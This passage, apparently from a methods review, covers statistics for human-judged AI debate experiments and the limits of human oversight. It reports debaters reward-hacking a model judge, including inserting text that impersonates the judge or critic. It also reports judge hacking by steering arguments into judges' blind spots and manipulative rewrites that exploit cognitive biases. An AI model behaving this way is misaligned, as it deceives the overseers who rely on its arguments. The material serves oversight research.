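The next table applies their formulas to 960 verdicts on 48 questions, with an assumed average variance of 0.14 per verdict, divided among people, questions and the remainder in the same shares as before. Accuracy under one protocol is assumed to correlate at 0.6 with accuracy under the other, across both people and questions.

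| Design | Standard error of the gap (points) | Chance of detecting a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, each judging one protocol | 4.5 | 56% |
| 20 people, each judging both protocols | 3.1 | 87% |
| 960 people, one verdict each | 2.6 | 96% |

Having everyone judge under both protocols recovers most of the precision the team lost by recruiting only 20 people. It requires no extra verdicts, but experience with one protocol can affect verdicts under the other. Judges may improve with practice, get tired, or guess what the experiment is about. If everyone uses the protocols in the same order, as in the COVID-19 study, the effects of practice can't be separated from those of the protocol. Having half of the people start with each protocol balances the general effects of practice across the two.

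Carry-over is harder to balance if it works mainly in one direction. Someone who has watched debaters expose each other's selective quotations may question a consultant more sharply afterwards, while judging a consultancy first may teach them less about debate. That would make consultancy look better than it is for a newcomer and shrink the gap between the protocols. The team can check for this by comparing the protocols on only each person's first block of verdicts, before any carry-over is possible. The power of this check is as low as in the first row of the table, or lower, because it uses only half of the verdicts.

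Carro and colleagues collected one verdict per person so that one debate would not contaminate the judgement of the next. This design also makes the design effect from persons exactly 1, but it requires many judges. At $29 each, recruiting 960 judges would alone cost almost $28,000.

Verdicts from different people can still be correlated because the questions are related. The 100 questions in that study came from ten topics, and within each topic the debaters had to argue consistently with the same true or false general belief. If a topic's false belief is unusually appealing, people will tend to get several of its questions wrong. The 92 people who answered the same question before and after a debate averaged about nine per topic. If verdicts within a topic had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 1.4, and the 92 verdicts would be worth about 65 independent ones.

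### Analysing people and questions together

Psychologists have long had this problem with words, faces and other stimuli. The abstract of *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) cites warnings going back to 1973, and reports substantial biases in analyses that ignore the variation from either participants or stimuli. The remedy is a mixed model, a regression that estimates several sources of variation at once. For a debate experiment, it describes each verdict as a sum:

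correctness = average + effect of the protocol + person's ability + person's own response to the protocol + question's easiness + question's own response to the protocol + remainder

The first two terms are fixed numbers to estimate. The model treats people and questions as random samples, so the standard error of the protocol effect accounts for the fact that the team might have drawn different ones. The data file has one row per verdict, with columns for the person, question and protocol. For right-or-wrong outcomes, a logistic version keeps predicted accuracies between 0% and 100%.

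The statistical model has to match the study design. Judd and colleagues found published analyses that treated stimuli as if each participant had seen different ones, when everyone had seen the same set. That amounts to ignoring the variation between stimuli and can produce many false positives. Judd and colleagues generally recommend including every source of variation that the design can estimate. If the software then fails to find a solution, which is a real risk with 20 people, they suggest dropping interactions that probably don't exist.

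Variation between questions also limits how much precision a team can gain by recruiting more judges. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that when everyone responds to the same stimuli, power approaches a maximum below 100% as the number of participants grows. In the two-protocol example, if the team had only 8 questions, the standard error of the gap could not fall below 2.9 points, however many judges it recruited. With 48 questions, the limit is 1.2 points.

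For the same number of verdicts, giving each person different questions is always at least as precise as giving everyone the same ones, but good questions are scarce. Judd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which small groups of people each get their own set. Four groups of five judges with 48 questions per group would use 192 questions, just within the 200 that Khan and colleagues had.

### The cluster bootstrap and its corrections

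A team that distrusts the mixed model's assumptions can use a cluster bootstrap. The team repeatedly draws people with replacement, keeps all the verdicts of each person drawn, and recalculates the gap. The standard deviation of the recalculated gaps estimates the standard error. To include variation between questions, the team also draws questions with replacement and weights each verdict by the number of times its person was drawn multiplied by the number of times its question was drawn. This version usually gives intervals that are slightly too wide because it counts some of the residual variation more than once.

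Resampling only people, by contrast, makes the interval too narrow when there are few of them. With k people, the bootstrap variance is (k − 1)/k times what it should be, and the usual multiplier of 1.96 is right only if the standard error is known exactly. The team can correct the variance and take the multiplier from the t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for error in estimating the standard error. For 20 people, the multiplier is 2.09, and the two corrections together widen the interval by about 10%. For six people, the multiplier is 2.57, and the interval becomes 44% wider. In a mixed model, the Satterthwaite approximation makes a similar correction by estimating the degrees of freedom from the variance components.

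When everyone judges both protocols, the team can calculate the gap between the two protocols for each person and run an ordinary t-test on the 20 gaps. This check is simple and needs no special software. It handles differences between people correctly but ignores differences between questions.

### When nearly every verdict is correct

Having few verdicts causes a separate problem from having few judges, even when each verdict comes from a different person. The textbook confidence interval for a proportion relies on a normal approximation that fails near 0% and 100%.

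Suppose true accuracy is 95% and the team collects 15 verdicts. There is a 46% chance that all 15 are correct, in which case the estimated variance is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A 95% interval computed this way therefore contains the true accuracy only about 54% of the time.

The Wilson interval avoids this. It contains every accuracy that a test at the 5% level would not reject, where the test calculates the variance from the accuracy being tested rather than the observed accuracy. With 15 correct verdicts out of 15, the interval runs from 80% to 100%. In this example, it contains the true accuracy about 96% of the time.

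*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* compares such methods in simulations and provides the best ones in a free software package called evalstats. For right-or-wrong data, the simulations covered 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%, with 2,000 simulated datasets for each combination of accuracy and sample size. The table shows average coverage, which is the percentage of intervals that contained the true value and should be 95%.

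| Number of verdicts | Normal approximation | Bootstrap | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 95.6 |
| 30 | 80.3 | 79.7 | 95.9 |
| 50 | 87.5 | 87.8 | 95.2 |
| 80 | 90.1 | 90.4 | 96.0 |
| 100 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 94.6 |

In the worst case, coverage was 16.6% for the normal approximation and 90.8% for Wilson. The averages exaggerate the problem for typical experiments, because seven of the 12 accuracies were within 10 points of 0% or 100%. When the simulations drew samples from real benchmark results, the normal approximation's coverage was 84.9% with 15 verdicts and 94.9% with 100. Still, the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate, so there is little reason not to use it. People were right in 88% of debates in the reading experiment, which is close enough to 100% for the choice of interval to matter in a small pilot.

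The bootstrap did no better than the normal approximation because every resample of 15 correct verdicts is also all correct. The documentation of evalstats's tests advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100. The software uses the Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two protocols on the same questions, and that interval's coverage was at least 90% in every simulated case.

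Wilson intervals assume independent verdicts, so an interval based on 950 verdicts from 20 people would be too narrow. A reasonable fix is to divide 950 by the design effect, here about 3.3, and use the result, about 290, as the sample size in the formula.

### Tuning PPI on a handful of verdicts

Combining human verdicts with a model's is most attractive when there are few human verdicts, but that is also when it is hardest to choose how much weight to give the model's verdicts.

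Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated exactly when power tuning helps in small samples. If human and model scores follow a normal distribution and model scores are unlimited, tuned PPI has a lower variance than n human scores alone only if

|ρ| > 1/√(n − 2)

If the correlation ρ is zero, tuning always does harm, because the estimated weight is never exactly zero and therefore adds noise.

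They also analysed cross-fitting, which splits the human verdicts in half, estimates the weight on each half and applies it to the other. This removes a small bias, but each weight comes from half as many verdicts, so the condition becomes |ρ| > 1/√(n/2 − 2). At the correlation of 0.24 from the COVID-19 debates, tuned PPI needs 20 human verdicts to match the variance of the human-only estimate, or about 40 with cross-fitting. The table shows how the variance changes relative to that estimate.

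| Human verdicts | Weight estimated from all of them | Cross-fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −0.2% | +6.0% |
| 50 | −3.6% | −1.4% |
| 100 | −4.7% | −3.6% |
| 200 | −5.2% | −4.7% |
| Unlimited | −5.8% | −5.8% |

For verdicts scored 0 or 1, these thresholds are probably too low. Mani and colleagues also derive a formula for cross-fitting that holds for any distribution. In the invented debate example with a ρ² of 0.11, it puts the break-even point at about 38 human verdicts, compared with 23 under the rule for normal scores. That rule also gave thresholds that were too low in their experiment on predicted protein structures. With a correlation of 0.81, it would require only 4 labels, or 8 with cross-fitting, but the gains began at about 10 and 20 respectively.

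The more serious problem is with the interval, because the standard method calculates it as if the estimated weight had been known in advance. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting interval is always narrower than the one from human verdicts alone, even when the estimate is less precise. With 20 labels in the protein data, the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting gave wider intervals with better coverage, but its estimates tended to be less accurate.

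In a simulation in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), coverage fell further short, to about 78.6% at the smallest labelled share tested. Either cross-fitting or a variance correction largely restored it.

The evalstats paper replies to Mani and colleagues that cross-fitting splits a sample that is already too small. In its own tests, cross-fitting kept false positives slightly closer to the intended rate when people judged a random sample of items. But the intervals were wider, there was no gain in power at the same error rate, and false positives rose sharply when the sample was not random. The software instead pulls the estimated weight towards a target:

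weight used = w × estimated weight + (1 − w) × target, with w = n/(n + 20)

The target is the share of 800 bootstrap resamples in which the estimated weight is at least 0.5, so it is near 1 for a judge that looks consistently informative and near 0 for a poor one. With 30 human verdicts, an estimated weight of 0.25 and a target of 0.05, the weight used would be 0.17. The software also widens the interval to account for uncertainty in the weight. In the simulations, this kept false positives near 5% but reduced power by a few percentage points when the judge was very good.

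*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends at least 30 human labels per condition, and the software does not report a corrected result with fewer than 15. It also advises against using a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 and suggests aiming for 0.4. The model judges in debates have values around 0.06, so by that standard they are not worth combining with a small human sample. Thirty human verdicts and a total of 300 model verdicts would be worth about 47 human verdicts at a ρ² of 0.4, but fewer than 32 at 0.06.

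A team that still wants to use the model verdicts can avoid the tuning error by fixing the weight beforehand, for example from an earlier experiment. Any fixed weight between zero and twice the best weight gives a lower variance than using the human verdicts alone, so even a rough guess on the low side is fairly safe.

A fixed weight also makes it easier to handle few people and few verdicts together. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that work on PPI has mostly assumed independent data, and leaves clustered data as a next step. With the weight fixed, the team can subtract the weighted model score from each human score and analyse the differences with the mixed model or cluster bootstrap described above. The team then adds back the weighted model average from the larger set of items, along with its small variance.

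### What to report

Readers can judge the precision of a small human study only if they know who gave the verdicts. The report should include:

- The number of people, questions and verdicts, and the largest number of verdicts from one person.
- Whether each person judged one protocol or several, in what order, and how the team assigned people and questions.
- The estimated shares of variance from persons and questions, or at least the ICC and the design effect.
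- The method behind each interval, including any small-sample correction.
- The result from human verdicts alone, next to any estimate that also uses model verdicts.
- For a combined estimate, the model version and prompt, how the team drew the items for people to judge, the ρ² in each protocol, and the weight and how the team chose it.
- The individual verdicts, with anonymous codes for person and question, so that others can redo the analysis.

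## How far a human confirmation reaches

A human study confirms a protocol only for the people who took part, the kind of question they judged and the debaters who wrote the arguments. If the reported figure also uses model verdicts, it depends on one judge model too. Any of these may change before a team uses the result.

These changes don't make the original estimate wrong about the original experiment, but a new estimate may be wrong if a team adds the old correction to new model verdicts. PPI requires people to judge a random sample of the items. An item includes its transcript, so new debaters create new items even when the questions stay the same, and the items people judged earlier are not a random sample of them.

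| What changes | Does the old correction fit new model verdicts? | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | No, the old items are no longer a random draw | Human verdicts on new transcripts |
| Kind of question | No, for the same reason | Human verdicts on the new kind |
| Judge model | No, although the draw is intact | The new model's verdicts on the old shared items |
| People | Yes, but only for people like the original ones | Verdicts from the new people |

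A new judge model is the easiest change to handle. The team can run it on the transcripts that people have already judged and calculate a new correction and weight, without any new human verdicts. Skipping this step could make the results wrong, because judge models can differ widely. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), three judge models checked the same 300 solutions for right answers reached by a shortcut. The Gemini judge flagged 26.4%, Claude 25.8% and GPT-5.2 46.4%. A new judge might also have kept different protocols in the screen, so the team should repeat its audit of the dropped ones.

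The kind of question can matter even when two experiments look alike. People were right in 88% of debates in Khan and colleagues' reading experiment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, also had language models debate stories that the judges had not read, this time detective stories with a known culprit. Their 369 judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second, or roughly 52% overall. These debates had no certified quotations, and the wrong answer was the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. (There were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the difference between 63% and 41% may come from the stories and not the order.)

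### Debaters trained to win

The AI debaters in the human experiments had no training in winning debates. Khan and colleagues came closest to such training by having their debaters submit the most persuasive of 16 drafts. Kenton and colleagues did train debaters in their 2026 experiment, using mathematics problems with known answers. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model wrote solutions, and a weaker, fixed model judged whether they were correct. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's votes it won. In the debate version, the solver model also played a critic, whose reward was the remaining share.

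Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking), so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge could distinguish right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The model gave every verdict in these debates and a program checked the answers, so the experiment cannot show whether human judges would have resisted the same pressure. It does show how much transcripts can change during training. Without a critic, the solver began to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. In debate, the critic often conceded that the solution was right early in training, but rarely did later.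 Its default prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but the reward overrode the instruction. Human judges of the early debates would have seen many concessions, and anyone who read only the prompt would have expected them to continue.

Training may also change the gap between protocols. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, consultancy became less accurate against a fixed judge as the AI agents grew more capable, while debate's accuracy stayed steady. When the judges were trained too, the protocols did about equally well. A 10-point advantage with untrained debaters could therefore grow or disappear after training.

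Old human verdicts cannot show whether people still judge as accurately after the debaters are trained further. In the invented example with 2,200 debates, people were right 87% of the time and the correction was 12 points. Suppose that further training lowers the model's accuracy from 76% to 66%. People may still be right 87% of the time if the debaters have learned to fool only the model, or 77% of the time if they have learned to fool people too. With the old shared items, plain PPI gives 78% in either case, which is 66% plus the 12-point correction. Tuned PPI gives about 85% in either case, because it relies mostly on the old human verdicts.

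### Steering debates towards shared errors

Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, after a paper by Voudouris, Witte and Akata. Irving and colleagues raised a similar worry in the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (2018). They asked whether any counterargument would work if a debater opened with a false statement that the judge already believed.

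A random sample of debates measures human judges' average accuracy, which can overstate how well they do against a trained debater who looks for the cases where they are least accurate. Suppose judges are right in 95% of debates on nine-tenths of topics, but in only 25% on the remaining tenth, where many of them share a false belief. On a random sample, they are right 88% of the time. If debaters learn to steer half of all debates into that tenth, the same judges' accuracy falls to 60%.

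Voudouris proposes juries as a partial remedy but warns that they can amplify an error the jurors share. The table shows the example with a majority vote of three people, whose mistakes are independent once the topic is fixed.

| Judge | Accuracy on a random sample (%) | Accuracy when half the debates are steered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 88 | 60 |
| Majority of three | 91 | 57 |

A human study with untrained debaters would favour the jury, and training would reverse the ranking. To guard against this, a team can have some debaters deliberately search for arguments that mislead people, and report those debates separately from the random sample. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* suggests that changing the debate protocol could partly reduce the problem. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued assigned statements, so their results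 describe average cases, not worst cases.

Liu and colleagues measured how much style alone can change people's verdicts. In 64 of their 68 debates, they rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a known bias by relying on early information, logical fallacies, jargon or extra length. The rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

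A rewrite was kept only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. Without this selection, the average rewrite might affect people less. But training also selects for what works on a judge, over many more attempts, so trained debaters might affect them more.

### Judges who defer to the model

People sometimes do well with a protocol for a reason that will not last. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could question a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. On academic knowledge questions, people who answered correctly had taken fewer conversational turns on average than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 compared with 5.6). Accuracy was highest among those who never consulted the model.

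Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. The pattern did not appear in questions about long stories, where a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole text and so from knowing the answer. But harder questions would also produce longer conversations and more mistakes, so the evidence for this strategy is indirect.

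A small example shows why the strategy fails as models improve. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, while the model is right on 75% of both groups. Alone, the person scores 70% and the model 75%. Together they score 85%, because the person corrects the model's mistakes on the familiar questions but can't catch them on the rest. If a later model knows everything the person knows, the person has nothing to correct, and the pair does no better than the model alone.

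Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Participants saw GPT-4's answer, knew that it was usually but not always right, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check. Participants were right 73% of the time with the suggestions and 74% without (p = 0.19). GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after about 1,700 hours of research, participants did no better than if they had believed every answer. They also became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research.

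The apparent result also depended on when participants were recruited. In the first wave of 67 people, the suggestions significantly lowered accuracy (p = 0.027), but in the second wave of 39 they made no significant difference. A team that stopped after the first wave would have reported that the suggestions reduce accuracy.

These protocols were much simpler than debate, but the comparison they used was demanding. Recchia and colleagues know of no published test in which a protocol with human judges beat a frontier model that chooses its own answer and argues for it. Debate's confirmed advantage of about 10 points is over a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time, and it does not extend to a consultant who is usually right.

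### Crowdworkers and trained overseers

Most of the human judges in recent experiments were online workers. Liu and colleagues paid theirs $4.50 for about 15 minutes of work, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. A professional overseer, by contrast, might judge debates for months and learn the debaters' habits.

Some evidence suggests that trained overseers would do better. Khan and colleagues found that inattention contributed to 25 mistaken verdicts in debates and 11 in consultancies, so more careful judges might gain more from debate than from consultancy. In the detective study, participants who based their explanations on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others were right 46% of the time. An overseer could learn to look for such evidence, although people who mention it may simply be more careful readers.

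Learning to spot manipulation might help too. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

Training has limits, however. Liu and colleagues cite research showing that even courtroom judges are prone to anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the information they see first. Professional overseers may also have a duller task than crowdworkers in a short oversight experiment, where one of the two answers is always wrong. AISI expects human auditors of AI systems to see work that is nearly all fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for rare failures.

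A team could include some trained overseers in the confirmation stage, but small differences between them and crowdworkers would be hard to detect. With 218 verdicts per protocol from each group and accuracies like those in the reading experiment, the study would have 80% power only if debate's advantage differed between the two groups by about 14 points or more.

### Many studies with the same judges

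If ten papers all find that debate helps model judges, the strength of that evidence depends on how independent the papers are. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about AI-generated safety research. They imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. The risk looks low if the papers are treated as independent, but the true risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same unproven assumption about how such systems work, even if every paper reports its own uncertainty correctly.

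They list three sources of such correlation, and each has a counterpart in oversight experiments. AI systems share weights and training data, for example when many studies use judges from one model family. Human reviewers share biases. Studies share methods, such as the QuALITY questions or the comparison with an assigned consultant.

Suppose ten studies each estimate debate's advantage with a standard error of 4 points. All use model judges from one family, whose results differ from human results by a shared error with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 6-point figure is optimistic, since the model and human results differed by between 6 and 12 points in the three studies that compared them. Averaging the ten studies reduces the sampling error to 1.3 points but does not reduce the shared error, so the total error is about 6.1 points. One human experiment with 218 verdicts per protocol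 has a standard error of 3.6 points, so it would estimate debate's advantage for human judges more accurately than all ten studies combined.

Switching to another company's judge may not help. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, the Gemini and Claude judges agreed closely (kappa 0.81), so a second study with the other model would add little. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three small language models beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

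Human studies are not fully independent either. Liu et al. and Carro et al. both recruited participants through Prolific, so their results may agree partly because of who signs up there. Bowkis et al. add that correlations can change suddenly. If debaters learned a trick that worked on every model in one family, all the results that depended on that family would become unreliable at once.

### When to check again

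The safest policy is to collect a fresh human sample after every change to the debaters or the questions. If the debaters change monthly and each sample has 200 verdicts, that comes to 2,400 verdicts a year for one protocol, or 360 hours at nine minutes each. Periodic spot checks take much less time and can also catch unannounced changes, such as a provider updating the judge model. But they detect a problem only after some delay, and the team needs a rule for when to stop trusting the model judge.

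Suppose the team uses the 12-point correction from the invented example, and people judge 50 randomly chosen current debates each month. The average difference between human and model scores then has a standard error of 6.4 points, too large for a single month to reveal a 12-point change reliably. A cumulative sum, a standard tool of industrial quality control, combines the months:

1. Subtract the month's difference from 12, to see how much the correction has shrunk.
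2. Subtract an allowance of 6 points, which is half the change the team wants to catch.
3. Add the result to the previous month's score, and reset the score to zero if it is negative.
4. Stop using the model judge when the score passes 13.

The monthly figures below are invented.

| Month | Human minus model accuracy (points) | Shrinkage minus allowance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
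| 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | −2 | 8 | 18 |

The team stops in month 4. The score was last at zero in month 1, so the change probably began soon after, and the team should also recheck its results from months 2 and 3. A second score with the signs reversed would catch a correction that had become too small.

If the verdicts are independent and the 12-point correction was initially right, the two scores together would give a false alarm about once every eight years. They would detect a real 12-point change after about three months on average, but a 5-point change would usually take more than a year to detect. The checks use 600 human verdicts a year, which take 90 hours.

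Checking every three months is far too slow while debaters are in training, since a whole training run could finish between two checks. It makes more sense to collect a fresh sample whenever the team trains new debaters or moves to a new kind of question, and to use the cumulative sum in between. For a new judge model, rescoring the latest shared items is enough.

The rule also requires questions with known answers. Kenton and colleagues point out that without them, developers cannot tell when reward hacking begins. A team could still track how often people and the model disagree, but a trick that fooled both would not show up as disagreement.
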